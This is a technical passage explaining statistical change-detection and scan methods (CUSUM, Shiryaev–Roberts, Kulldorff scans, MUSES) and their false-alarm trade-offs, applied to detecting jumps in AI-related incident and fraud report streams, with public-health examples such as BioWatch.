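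A detector with a long average run length can still have a high chance of an early false alarm. A rule that has a 50% chance of raising an alarm in the first week, and otherwise waits until week 1,039, also has an average run length of 520 weeks. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, studied a class of detectors without this problem, for which the chance of a false alarm within t weeks is at most t divided by the guaranteed run length. CUSUM with known rates belongs to this class, so the detector above has at most a 10% chance of a false alarm in its first year. Ramdas also shows that the allowance for false alarms can grow with accumulated exposure instead of calendar time, which might suit AI systems whose use is growing quickly.

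### The trade-off between delay and false alarms

After a change, the sum rises each week by an average of

*I = λ₁ ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀),*

which statisticians call the information per observation. A sum that has to climb from zero to ln(run length) in steps averaging I takes about

*delay ≈ ln(run length) / I.*

For a rise from 10 to 15, the information is 1.08 a week and the delay is 6.25 / 1.08, or about 6 weeks. For a rise from 10 to 11, with a detector tuned to that rise, the information is 0.048 a week and the delay is about 129 weeks. When the rise is small, the information is roughly the square of the rise divided by twice the baseline, so halving the rise roughly quadruples the delay.

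The formula is accurate only for very long run lengths, and for small rises it is too pessimistic. The reason is that e^h is a minimum, and the real run length can be much longer. In an example from Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, a threshold of 2.84 gives an average run length of 100, while e^2.84 is only 17. David Siegmund's approximation is more accurate because it allows for the last count carrying the sum past the threshold. It puts the real run length of the detector tuned to 15 at about 2,800 weeks, and that of the detector tuned to 11 at nearly 16,000. An agency that will accept one false alarm in 520 weeks can therefore lower the thresholds to about 4.6 and 3.0, and the delays become shorter:

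| Rate after the rise | Information per week | Delay by the formula | Delay with a real run length of 520 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.048 | 129 weeks | 49 weeks |
| 12 | 0.19 | 33 weeks | 19 weeks |
| 15 | 1.08 | 6 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 20 | 3.86 | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds ln(10) = 2.3 to the threshold. This delays detection by about 2 weeks for a rise to 15, and the delay grows as the rise gets smaller, reaching about 48 weeks for a rise to 11.

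Detection time depends as much on the size of the data stream as on the size of the rise. The AI Incident Database averages about 0.6 self-driving car incidents a month. If that rate doubled, a detector allowed one false alarm in ten years would need about 21 months to detect the change by the formula, and perhaps half that with a lower threshold. In a stream of 1,000 reports a week, a 10% rise would show within two weeks, if the counts vary no more than a Poisson process would.

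### When the rise is not the expected size

Nobody knows beforehand how large a jump in deployed capability will be or how strongly it will affect a given stream, and a detector tuned to the wrong size can fail badly. With the detector tuned to 15, the sum rises on average only if the true rate is above 12.3. If the rate goes from 10 to 11, the average contribution is 11 × 0.405 − 5 = −0.54 a week, so the sum keeps falling back to zero however long the rise lasts, and an alarm requires a chance cluster of high counts. With the threshold at 6.25, Siegmund's approximation puts the average wait at about 240 weeks and the chance of an alarm in the first year at about one in five. Lowering the threshold to 4.6 shortens the wait to around 87 weeks, but the detector would still probably miss the rise in the first year.

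Tuning a detector to too small a rise delays detection much less than tuning it to too large a one. A detector tuned to 11, with a real run length of 520 weeks, catches a rise to 15 in about 8 weeks instead of 5. It is therefore safer to tune a single detector to the smallest rise that would justify an investigation.

Another remedy is to run several detectors side by side. *Multichart Schemes for Detecting Changes in Disease Incidence* points out that which detector raises the alarm also gives a rough idea of the size of the rise. Three detectors tuned to 11, 12 and 15 can share one allowance for false alarms if each threshold goes up by ln(3), or about 1.1. By the delay formula, this adds one week to the delay at 15 and 23 weeks at 11.

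The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) method estimates the size of the rise from the data, using whichever value of λ₁ fits best. The simple week-to-week rule no longer works, and *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes versions that search only a recent window to save computing time. Fitting λ₁ to the data also makes chance patterns look more like real changes. With 11 as the smallest rise of interest, Lorden's bound for this method requires a threshold of nearly 12 to guarantee the same 520 weeks, which almost doubles the delay in detecting a rise to 15. *Beyond boundaries* calls the bound "usually overly pessimistic", so the actual increase in delay should be smaller.

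### Alternatives to CUSUM

The single-point chart, which Walter Shewhart introduced for factories around 1930, raises an alarm when a single observation reaches a limit. With a baseline of 10 and a limit of 21, it has a false alarm about once in 630 weeks. It takes 12 weeks on average to detect a rise to 15, more than twice as long as CUSUM. But it detects a rise to 25 in 1.2 weeks on average, slightly faster than the 1.4 weeks of a CUSUM tuned to 15. This fits the theory that the single-point chart maximizes the probability of an alarm at the first observation after the change. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) proves that the chart is also the best choice in the worst case if only that first observation counts. The chart would be better suited to detecting a sudden cyberattack on many targets than slow growth in fraud.

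An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) replaces the sum with an average in which older counts gradually lose weight. If each new count has a weight of 0.2, the rule is

*Zₜ = 0.2 xₜ + 0.8 Zₜ₋₁.*

This average starts at 10, and its limit is three of its own standard deviations above the baseline. It passes the limit in week 8 of the invented series, three weeks before CUSUM raises the alarm. But the CUSUM threshold of 6.25 is strict. With a threshold of 4.6, CUSUM falls just short in week 8 and raises the alarm in week 10. One series can't show which method is better. EWMA doesn't require the user to specify λ₁, although the choice of weight has a similar effect, since small weights make it more sensitive to small, lasting rises. However, a run of low counts just before a change can pull the average well below the baseline and delay the alarm, whereas a CUSUM can never fall below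 zero.

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is the closest relative of CUSUM. CUSUM uses the best starting week, while Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting weeks:

*Rₜ = (1 + Rₜ₋₁) × (likelihood ratio of week t), starting from R₀ = 0.*

A threshold of 520 guarantees an average run length of at least 520 weeks. In the invented series, R rises from 144 in week 9 to 964 in week 10, so the alarm comes one week before CUSUM's. *Beyond boundaries* summarizes a 2009 comparison by Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, which found that CUSUM has the shorter average delay when the change comes early in the monitoring and Shiryaev–Roberts when it comes late. A late change seems closer to the situation in AI surveillance, which might run for years before a real jump.

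The best method depends on how delay is measured. Moshe Pollak's 1985 measure averages over the possible histories before a change instead of taking the worst one, and for decades nobody had a general exact solution at a fixed run length. In *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection*, Tajer (2026) searched over all possible rules and found that the solution is a generalized Shiryaev–Roberts procedure whose settings change over time. In one simple model with yes-or-no observations, it is strictly better than any Shiryaev–Roberts rule with a constant threshold. The result still assumes known distributions and independent observations. For AI data, mistakes in those assumptions matter much more than the choice among the three methods that accumulate evidence.

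### An estimated baseline

In practice λ₀ is an estimate, and any error in it affects the sum every week. Suppose an analyst estimates the baseline at 9 when it is really 10, and tunes the detector to a 50% rise. With a threshold of 6.25, the real run length is then about 200 weeks instead of the guaranteed 520. With 20 weeks of past data, the probability of an underestimate at least this large is about 8%.

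More baseline data helps, but slowly. In Gandy and Kvaløy's simulations of detectors with a target run length of 100, the real run length still varied substantially between baseline samples of 1,000 observations. Small counts make the problem worse. Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026) found in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts* that with a mean count of 0.1, the standard deviation of the real run length was 44% of its average even after 1,000 baseline observations. Across all the cases they examined, the real run length had a 40–60% chance of falling below its target.

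Adjusting the threshold so that the run length is right on average does not solve this. A few of the possible baseline samples produce extremely long run lengths, which raise the average and hide the many short ones. Gandy and Kvaløy note that the adjustment can even produce more detectors with frequent false alarms. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) similarly notes that estimated limits can raise the probability of early false alarms even when the average run length increases.

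A better remedy is to require that the real run length reach its target with, say, 95% probability. Gandy and Kvaløy do this by bootstrapping, which means drawing many artificial baseline samples from a model of the data to see how much the threshold should vary. They report modestly longer delays in their simulated examples. But Heidema and colleagues show that the bootstrap misses the required probability when counts are small, and fails altogether if every past count is zero. Their exact method instead sets the threshold as if the true baseline were at the upper end of its confidence interval.

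Using the upper confidence limit for the baseline delays detection more when there is less past data. Suppose 20 weeks of data average 10. The upper 95% limit for the baseline is then 11.2, the threshold rises from 4.6 to about 8.8, and the delay in detecting a rise to 15 goes from 5 weeks to about 9. With 100 weeks of data, the delay would be only about 6 weeks.

Heidema and colleagues tested their method on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, among travelers returning from 86 countries. They used three years of data for the baselines and monitored the next seven. The ordinary CUSUM raised 26 alarms, of which 14 matched documented outbreaks and 12 did not. Their adjusted version raised ten, nine of which matched outbreaks, so it avoided 11 false alarms but lost five true ones. The test was somewhat lenient because they dated cases by clinic visit, although the reports arrived later, and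 looked for evidence of an outbreak only where an alarm had occurred. Still, the data are much like AI incident data, with short histories, many separate series and counts that are often zero.

### Excess variance and correlation

AI incident counts probably vary more than a Poisson model assumes, which can make a Poisson CUSUM raise far too many false alarms. If the variance is four times the mean, the detector with a threshold of 6.25 will raise a false alarm about every 20 to 40 weeks instead of every 2,800. A single extreme count can account for most of the rise that triggers a false alarm, and a count of 28 is enough to reach the threshold from zero.

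The direct remedy is to compute the likelihood ratio from a distribution with the right variance, such as the negative binomial. With four times the variance, each week's count provides about a quarter as much information, and the delay in detecting a rise to 15 grows from 6 weeks to more than 20. The correction also removes much of the advantage of large streams. If a stream of 1,000 reports a week has a standard deviation of 100 instead of the Poisson value of 32, a 10% rise takes about 13 weeks to detect.

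Correlation between weeks has a similar effect. If a high week tends to lead to another high week for ordinary reasons, the sum partly counts the same evidence twice and reaches the threshold too often. The standard correction is to compare each count with the value predicted from the preceding counts. Xie and colleagues report that CUSUM in this form remains optimal for very long run lengths, under some technical conditions. When the correlation between successive weeks is 0.5 and fades steadily over longer gaps, the information about a lasting rise falls to a third, and a detection delay of 6 weeks becomes about 17.

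Some newer methods don't require the analyst to specify the whole distribution. *E-detectors* (2022) introduced detectors of the type that Ramdas studied, with a guaranteed run length even when the analyst knows only, for example, that observations lie between fixed limits. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends the approach to normal data with unknown variance and to a simple kind of correlated data. Raw incident counts have no fixed upper limit, so the bounded version would better suit a proportion, such as the share of fraud reports that mention AI. A detector that allows for more possible distributions generally needs more evidence, so it takes somewhat longer to detect a change.

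*Non-Parametric Quickest Mean Change Detection* (2021) describes a robust detector for a baseline that varies within known limits. It tests the least favorable pair of possibilities, meaning the two that are hardest to tell apart, and allows the distribution to keep varying both before and after the change. If the ordinary rate may be anywhere from 9 to 11 and the rise goes to at least 15, the analyst would test 11 against 15. The information falls from 1.08 to 0.65, and the delay grows from 6 weeks to about 10. The method works only if the limits hold, and a series that grows every month would soon exceed them unless the analyst modeled the trend.

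### Slow rises

CUSUM's optimality results assume a sudden step, but the effects of a new AI capability may spread over months as people adopt it. Suppose the weekly rate rises steadily from 10 to 15 over 25 weeks. For the first 12 weeks it stays below 12.3, the level above which the statistic of a detector tuned to 15 rises on average. With a threshold of 6.25, the detector would take 6 weeks to signal a sudden step to 15, but it signals this gradual increase only after about 24 weeks, when the rate has nearly reached 15. Chance fluctuations will trigger some alarms sooner.

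Detectors in other fields also catch sudden changes faster than gradual ones. In *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026), a study of radio interference, sudden steps were detected within a few hundred samples, but gradual rises took about ten times as long. In *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025), gradual changes took longer to detect than sudden ones of the same size, at every size tested.

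A CUSUM can use the expected shape of the rise in place of a fixed λ₁. The evidence from a given week then depends on when the rise is assumed to have begun, so the week-to-week rule no longer applies. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (2021) limits the search for the starting week to a recent window to keep the computation manageable. If the shape is uncertain, the analyst can treat the rise as a series of stages of unknown length. Xie and colleagues describe two such methods that still allow simple updating.

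These methods can recover only a little of the lost time. Even a detector built for a climb of exactly 0.2 a week would need about 22 weeks to gather the same amount of evidence, just 2 fewer than the ordinary CUSUM. Most of the delay occurs because the early weeks of a slow rise hardly differ from the baseline. Adding a second independent stream of data of the same size, climbing at the same pace, would help more than a better formula, cutting the 22 weeks to about 17.

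## Scan statistics and the search across many data streams

A CUSUM tracks a series the analyst chose in advance, but an AI event may affect only a part of the data that nobody thought to track. *Fast subset scan for spatial pattern detection* (Neill, 2012) gives the example of fever cases that rise by 20% at three local hospitals. The rise may be too small to notice at any one hospital, and in the citywide total it is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. A scan statistic is a test that searches many groups and time windows for the most surprising excess and corrects for how many it searched.

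### Kulldorff's statistic

The statistician Martin Kulldorff published the standard version in 1997 and developed SaTScan, free software for running it. The method has five steps:

1. List the candidate windows. A window is a group of cases over a stretch of time, such as all visits from three neighboring ZIP codes in the past two days. Windows can overlap, and for early warning they all end today.
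2. Calculate the count expected in each window if nothing unusual has happened.
3. Score each window by how far its count exceeds the expected one.
4. Keep the highest score.
5. Simulate many data sets in which nothing has happened, search each in exactly the same way, and keep its highest score. The real result is significant at the 5% level if it ranks among the top 5% of all these maxima.

If there are C cases in all, and a window contains c where E were expected, its score is

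*c ln(c/E) + (C − c) ln((C − c)/(C − E)) when c > E, and 0 otherwise.*

This is a log-likelihood ratio, like the one in CUSUM, except that the size of the rise comes from the data.

Suppose an agency receives 200 reports of AI-enabled fraud in a week. Insurers have sent 4% of such reports in the past, so the agency expects 8 from them, but it gets 20. The first term is 20 × ln(20/8) = 18.3. The second is 180 × ln(180/192) = −11.6, because the agency expected 192 reports from other industries and got 180. The score is the sum, 6.7, so the data are about 820 times as probable under the best-fitting higher share for insurers as under the usual 4%.

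Whether 6.7 is remarkable depends on how many windows the agency searched. If it had decided beforehand to check only insurers, chance would produce 20 or more reports about once in 5,700 weeks. Now suppose the agency checks 25 equally common industries, including insurers. It could also check other labels, such as the type of fraud, each with 25 equally common values and unrelated to the rest. Forty labels in all would give 1,000 windows.

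| Windows searched | Chance that at least one contains 20 or more | Count needed to keep this chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 14 |
| 25 | 0.4% | 18 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 22 |
| 10,000 | 83% | 24 |

The same 20 reports are strong evidence in a search of 25 windows and almost none in a search of 10,000. But the required count rises slowly with the number of windows. Searching 10,000 windows instead of 1,000 raises it by only two reports, which is a good argument for searching widely.

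Real windows overlap, so the correction has no simple formula, and step 5 uses simulations instead. *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection* describes a version that needs no population figures. It shuffles the dates among the recorded cases, which preserves the total for each day and each place but breaks any link between date and place. In New York, the windows were circles with a radius of up to 5 km and lasted one to seven days. The strongest signal by home address, on February 9, 2002, covered 17 ZIP codes with 63 diarrhea cases in two days, compared with 34.7 expected. A citywide rise, probably due to rotavirus, began the next day.

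An early trial also produced highly significant signals that were caused by missing hospital data. Poor estimates of the expected counts can cause false alarms too. When the researchers used each ZIP code's count from a week earlier as its expected count, they found at least one "significant" outbreak on every day of the year, because the calculation ignored chance variation in the earlier count.

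Simulated maxima are reliable only if the model used to generate them fits the data. *An empirical comparison of spatial scan statistics for outbreak detection* (Neill, 2009) measured false signals at a nominal 5% level on days without a simulated outbreak. The Poisson methods gave false signals on about 5–7% of days for hospital visits, but on 11–57% for pharmacy sales, which vary far more than a Poisson process. Neill recommends comparing each day's highest score with the highest scores of past days instead. That requires a long history, which AI data usually lack. Another option is to simulate from a more realistic model. *Gaussian Process Subset Scanning for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Non-iid Data* (2018) uses one in which nearby points are correlated.

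### When everything rises at once

Kulldorff's score compares a window with the rest of the data, so it can't detect a rise that affects everything equally. If each of 25 industries is expected to send 4 reports but sends 8, each still has its usual 4% share of the total, so every score is zero.

An expectation-based scan compares the count *c* with a forecast *E* from past data and ignores what happens outside the window. Its score is *c ln(c/E) + E − c*, again for counts above *E*. For all 25 industries together, with 200 reports where 100 were expected, the score is 38.6. Neill added simulated outbreaks covering all of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to real records of respiratory visits. At one false alarm a month, the expectation-based Poisson scan detected all of these outbreaks and Kulldorff's scan detected 35–40%. Kulldorff's scan did better on small outbreaks in data with high daily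 counts.

A better general-purpose AI model could raise counts in many industries at once. An expectation-based scan would detect that, but only if its forecast is good, and forecasts of fast-growing AI series are poor. If the forecast is 20% too low everywhere, the scan will report an excess everywhere. Kulldorff's scan is unaffected by this error because a mistake in the overall growth rate cancels out. It would be reasonable to use his scan to detect changes in the mix of incidents and a separate CUSUM to monitor the total, so that uncertainty about growth affects only the CUSUM.

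### What replaces geography

Disease spreads between neighbors, so circles on a map are natural windows. AI misuse has no comparable map. A fraud method can reach victims on several continents in a day, and the place where somebody reports it may say little about where it came from. An analyst has to choose other dimensions:

| Dimension | A change that would stand out | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
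| Software vendor | Many new flaws in one company's products | A general gain in finding flaws is spread over all vendors |
| Attack technique | Automation of one method | A new method has no label yet |
| Industry | A campaign against hospitals or banks | Some industries report far more than others |
| Occupation | AI taking over one kind of work | Labor data come late and in broad groups |
| Language | Scams in a language that older models wrote badly | Small languages have few reports |
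| Model family | Misuse that follows one release | Victims rarely know which model an attacker used |

How the reports are grouped determines what the scan can find. Suppose 20 vendors each expect 10 reports of software flaws a month, and a quarter of all reports normally concern memory errors. A new AI tool then finds 40 extra memory errors, spread evenly over the vendors. Each vendor has 12 reports instead of 10, which gives an expectation-based score of 0.2, and the total across all vendors scores only 3.8. Grouping the same reports by type of flaw gives 90 memory errors where 50 were expected, for a score of 12.9.

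New York's data show the same dependence in practice. The researchers ran their scan once by patients' home ZIP code and once by hospital. At the threshold they used, the ZIP code scan gave two signals and the hospital scan gave six, and none of the signals matched. The shape of the scanned area also matters, because a scan with circles has little power to find an outbreak along a single street.

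Some dimensions of AI data have a structure that can substitute for distance. Occupations and attack techniques come in hierarchies, so an analyst can use a whole branch as a window and combine only related categories. TreeScan, a companion program linked from SaTScan's *Bibliography* page, searches such trees. Model families could also form a tree, with versions under each developer.

Analysts should limit the number of dimensions they search. With six dimensions of ten values each, 200 incidents would be spread over a million combinations, and the expected count in most narrow windows would be far below one. Analysts should also choose the dimensions before looking at the data. If they try a seventh because the first six showed nothing, the simulations have to include all seven.

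### Searching combinations

An event may affect several categories that are not adjacent in any list, such as banks, law firms and hospitals. With 30 industries, there are about a billion possible combinations. Neill (2012) proved that for many scores, including both of those above, the highest-scoring combination can be found by ranking the categories by the ratio of actual to expected count, then scoring only the top one, the top two, and so on. For 30 industries, this requires only 30 scores.

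Four industries are enough to show how it works:

| Industry | Count | Expected | Ratio | Score of this industry and those above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 12 | 6 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Law firms | 15 | 10 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Hospitals | 11 | 10 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Retailers | 8 | 10 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Banks and law firms together have the highest score, and no other combination can exceed it.

The shortcut saves computing time, but an unrestricted search can still pick out whichever categories happen to be high. By a rough calculation, the best combination of 30 equally large industries scores about 6 even when nothing has happened, so a score of 6 or 7 would be little evidence of a real change. Limiting the search to related categories lowers the score expected from chance alone.

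With several attributes, the program finds the best set of values for one while holding the others fixed, moves on to the next attribute, and repeats until the score stops improving. This search can stop at a result that is good but not the best, so the program runs it from several random starting points. *Machine Learning for Drug Overdose Surveillance* (Neill and Herlands, 2017) describes such a scan of about 2,000 fatal overdoses in Allegheny County from 2008 to 2015. The attributes were ZIP code, age, sex, race and the presence of each of 27 drugs.

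The scan found two known groups of deaths involving fentanyl, a powerful opioid, and added detail about them. The second group consisted of 26 deaths in March and April 2015. Only 11 of these victims had heroin in their bodies, which suggested that dealers were selling fentanyl as heroin. Neill and Herlands say that running the scan daily would have identified this group by March 29. The scan also found a small group of deaths among elderly Black men near downtown Pittsburgh that nobody had identified before.

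Like AI incident reports, these records have many attributes and few cases. But the study was retrospective and doesn't report how many high-scoring groups were of no interest to the county. It therefore shows what such a scan can find, not how much work it would create.

### Text scans without categories

All the methods so far need someone to define the categories first. "Pre-syndromic" surveillance instead searches free text for groups of similar cases before anyone has defined a syndrome for them. The best-tested system is MUSES (multidimensional semantic scan), which Nobles, Lall and colleagues developed with New York City's health department and described in *Presyndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats* (2022).

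MUSES uses a topic model, which finds sets of words that tend to occur together. It learns 25 ordinary topics from past emergency visits, such as "vomiting, nausea, diarrhea". Every hour it learns 25 more from the latest three hours of visits, making them as different as possible from the ordinary ones. It assigns each patient to the closest topic, then runs an expectation-based scan over combinations of new topic, time window (one to three hours), hospital (one or all), age range and sex.

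*Semantic Scan* (2016), an earlier version, includes a test of the program on a kind of illness that was new to it. The researchers set aside the complaints for one diagnosis, then inserted them into hospital records as an artificial outbreak. The same test would be easy to run for AI, using one known type of AI fraud.

The first trial of MUSES covered 28 million visits to 53 hospitals from 2010 to 2016. Health department staff rated the 500 highest-scoring clusters from MUSES and 500 from a scan of single keywords, without knowing which method had produced each one. They judged 320 of the MUSES clusters and 246 of the keyword clusters to be meaningful groups of cases. Far fewer were worth investigating, with 26 MUSES clusters and 17 keyword clusters among the top 200 rated as highly relevant, while 28 of the MUSES clusters were traffic accidents. MUSES learned its ordinary topics from a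 sample of all six years, including the years after each alarm, so the trial was not a true replay.

A second trial, on data from January to September 2016, avoided this problem by learning them from the year before. It compared a fixed version of MUSES with one in which staff could mark topics to monitor or ignore. Staff rated each day's top five clusters from each version. The version with feedback found 49 highly relevant clusters, compared with 32 for the fixed one. Feedback also reduced the number of clusters similar to ones staff had chosen to ignore from 78 to 3.

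Five clusters a day over 19 two-week periods comes to 1,330 per version. Even with feedback, only 49 of these, about one in 27, were highly relevant. Most of the improvement was in familiar events, since 18 of the 49 came from topics that staff had asked to monitor. The other 31 came from newly learned topics and were about as many as the fixed version found in total, though they covered a wider range of events. Neither trial measured how many real events MUSES missed.

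Nobles and colleagues also ran MUSES on New York's visits from March to June 2020. At least 30 of the 33 highest-scoring clusters were related to COVID-19, and most did not contain the name of the disease. But the first clear cluster appeared on March 18, 17 days after the city confirmed its first case. An illness that begins with cough and fever looks like many others until there are a lot of cases. A sudden improvement in AI-written phishing could go unnoticed in the same way, since victims would describe it in the words they already use for phishing.

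New words can also cause false alarms. Nobles and colleagues warn that a hospital's change in terminology can look like a new cluster. AI reports would have this problem constantly, because each new model or product has a name that no earlier report contains. An analyst could replace all such names with a single placeholder before running the scan, but the scan could then no longer use model family as a dimension. The Machine Learning for Good Laboratory has published the MUSES code, so a trial on incident reports or descriptions of software flaws could build on it.

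### Pooling evidence from several streams

An event too weak to detect in any one stream may be detectable in several together. *Fast subset scan for multivariate event detection* (Neill, McFowland and Zheng, 2012) compares two ways of combining streams. One adds up the actual and expected counts across streams and computes a single score from the totals, which assumes that every affected stream rises by the same percentage. The other, from Kulldorff, scores each stream separately and adds the scores.

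Suppose one stream has 30 reports where 20 were expected, and another has 120 where 100 were expected. Adding the counts gives 150 reports where 120 were expected, for a score of 3.5. Scoring the streams separately gives 2.2 and 1.9, or 4.0 when added before rounding. The sum of the separate scores is always at least as high as the score for the combined counts, for chance patterns as well as real ones, so it needs a higher threshold.

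In tests on 16 streams of emergency visits with simulated outbreaks, adding scores detected outbreaks 0.2 to 0.5 days sooner than adding counts at one false alarm a month, when both methods searched flexible groups of neighboring ZIP codes. But adding scores was worse at identifying which streams had changed. When an artificial event affected only one of two streams, adding scores wrongly included the other 63% of the time, compared with 26% for adding counts, but adding counts often missed a stream that the event affected only weakly.

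For AI, knowing which streams changed may matter more than detecting the change half a day sooner, because the number of affected streams helps distinguish a capability jump from a new fraud method. Adding the streams' scores together would tend to make a new fraud method look like a capability jump.

Simple totals can also mask a rise in a small stream. Suppose one stream averages 2,500 with a standard deviation of 50, and another averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10. A rise of 15 in the second stream is 1.5 standard deviations for that stream but only 0.3 for the total. Both methods that Neill and colleagues tested avoid this problem by searching over subsets of streams, including each stream alone.

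Both methods assume that streams vary independently apart from the event's effect, but shared causes violate this assumption. One widely read story about voice cloning could increase calls to a fraud hotline, entries in an incident database and posts on social media in the same week. Even after Neill (2009) adjusted pharmacy sales for weekday, month and holidays, correlations between products ranged from 0.42 to 0.66.

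Correlation between streams can greatly increase false alarms. If an analyst averages five equally variable, independent streams and sets the limit at three standard deviations, the average should exceed it by chance about once in 740 periods. If every pair of streams instead has a correlation of 0.5, the average exceeds the same limit by chance about once in 24 periods. Raising the limit restores the false alarm rate, but the extra streams still add little information. With that correlation, the average of any number of streams is no more precise than the average of two independent ones.

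Adding one stream with a different origin is therefore better than adding several that depend on the same newspapers. A comparison stream, such as reports of fraud that doesn't involve AI, could also help. These reports should rise with general press coverage of scams but not with AI capability, so a rise in both these and reports of AI fraud would suggest that press coverage was the cause.

A scan can miss a real jump if the effects reach different streams at different times. If a jump affects intrusion reports after two weeks and employment figures after four months, a scan of the past month will never include both. Lengthening the window to four months would dilute the early signal with weeks of ordinary data. Shifting each stream by its usual delay works if the delays are known and stable. Otherwise, the scan has to search over possible delays. Trying five for each of four streams multiplies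 the number of candidates by up to 625, and the threshold has to rise accordingly. Even then, pooling can't produce an alarm before the slower data arrive.

Pooling also weakens the signal of an event that affects only one stream. A rise of four standard deviations in one of five independent streams is a rise of only 1.8 standard deviations in their average. A search over subsets would still find the rise, but no second stream would support it, so the first step would be to check whether a cleared backlog or a new reporting form had caused it.

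## Alarm thresholds, false alarms and base rates

All of these detectors need a threshold, and statisticians usually set it by how often they can tolerate a false alarm. But an official who receives an alarm needs to know the probability that it is real. This probability, called the positive predictive value, depends on both the detector and the base rate (how often real jumps occur). If jumps are rare enough, even a very accurate detector will be wrong nearly every time it goes off.

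### One stream and one jump a year

Suppose an agency checks one data stream every week, and a jump that affects the stream occurs once a year on average. The detector raises an alarm in 80% of the weeks in which a jump occurs (its sensitivity) and in 5% of all other weeks. If *p* is the probability of a jump in a given week, here 1/52, Bayes' rule gives

*positive predictive value = (p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false alarm rate).*

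Over an average year there are 0.8 true alarms and 51 × 0.05 = 2.55 false ones, so about 24% of alarms are real.

The calculation is easier with odds. Before any alarm, the odds of a jump in a given week are 1 to 51. An alarm is 16 times as likely in a week with a jump as in a week without one (80% divided by 5%). It therefore raises the odds to 16 to 51, which is again a probability of 24%.

This detector's average run length is only 20 weeks. If it gave one false alarm in 520 weeks with the same sensitivity, 89% of its alarms would be real. However, raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also makes a detector miss more jumps. *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak* describes this trade-off in simulations. Syndromic surveillance detected up to half of the outbreaks before a doctor diagnosed the first case, but settings sensitive enough to detect a substantial share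 also gave frequent false alarms.

### Twenty streams

Suppose the agency adds 19 streams that the jump doesn't affect and issues an alert if any of the 20 goes off. The streams are independent, and each has the same 5% false alarm rate. In an ordinary week, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so the agency issues about 33 false alerts a year. In the week of the jump, an alert is 92% likely, though sometimes only because an unaffected stream happened to be high. About 3% of alerts coincide with a jump.

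The example is deliberately harsh because the extra streams contribute only noise. But an agency doesn't know beforehand which streams a jump will affect, so it can't leave out the useless ones. To bring the overall false alarm rate back to 5%, it would have to cut the rate for each stream to about 0.26%, which would make the one useful stream less sensitive.

### BioWatch

The US Department of Homeland Security started BioWatch in 2003 to give early warning of a biological attack. Air samplers in more than 30 cities collect particles, which laboratories test for the DNA of dangerous microbes. From 2003 through 2014 the program declared 149 positive results, about one a month, and none came from an attack, according to *DHS Should Not Pursue BioWatch Upgrades or Enhancements*, a 2015 report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency.

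The tests were not especially inaccurate. The National Academies note in their review that the laboratories had analyzed millions of samples, so fewer than one in 10,000 produced an alarm. But even a low false alarm rate produces some alarms across that many samples, and because there were no attacks, all of them were false.

Most of the alarms came from tests for the bacterium that causes tularemia. This bacterium has harmless relatives in the environment, which scientists had no reason to look for before BioWatch. Homeland Security did not consider the results false positives, because the tests had found the DNA they were designed to find. An AI surveillance system could have the same problem if it correctly detected a rise in fraud reports that had nothing to do with a gain in capability.

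A false bioterrorism alarm in Washington in 2005 led officials to consider closing the National Mall. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015) reports that health authorities in Washington and other cities decided to disregard the alerts, sometimes after hours of tense discussion.

The program adopted a stricter criterion for a positive result in 2011, and in December 2012 it added tests that distinguish the dangerous bacterium from its relatives. It then had no alarms through 2014. GAO did not establish that the changes were the reason, since the yearly numbers had varied widely before. GAO also found that Homeland Security lacked reliable information on whether the system could detect an attack. A stricter criterion generally lowers sensitivity, but the program could not measure the loss from its operating records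 because there had been no attacks to detect. Operating records for an AI warning system would have the same gap if real jumps were rare.

### A second check

Suppose that after each alarm the agency consults a second source, which also has 80% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate, and whose errors are independent of the first source's. If the second source agrees, the odds of a jump rise by another factor of 16, from 16:51 to 256:51. The positive predictive value rises from 24% to 83%, and both sources raise a false alarm together only about once in eight years. However, sensitivity falls to 64%, because both sources have to detect the jump.

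For the 20-stream system, the same check raises the share of real alerts from 3% to about 31%.

Most of this gain depends on the two sources giving false alarms independently. Suppose both draw on press reports, so that whenever the first gives a false alarm, the second has a 40% chance of giving one too. Agreement then only doubles the odds that the jump is real, and the positive predictive value is 39% instead of 83%.

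The agency also has to name the second source in advance. If it accepts agreement between any two of its 20 streams, chance alone will produce an alert in about 13 weeks a year, and only 4% of alerts will be real when the jump affects a single stream. Requiring more streams to agree helps if a jump affects many of them. If the jump affects five, and the agency waits for any four of the 20 to go off together, about half of its alerts will be real.

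*Correction to: The effectiveness of syndromic surveillance for the early detection of waterborne outbreaks* lists a 2011 simulation study in which combining several streams gave 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity (a 1% false alarm rate). At those rates, with one capability jump a year and weekly checks, 61% of alarms would be real.

Waiting for another week of data from the same stream can also serve as a second check, but it delays any response by a week. New York's health department often lacked the information to start an investigation, so it waited to see whether a signal continued the next day. Balter and colleagues point out that waiting gives up the speed the system was meant to provide.

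### How often does AI capability jump?

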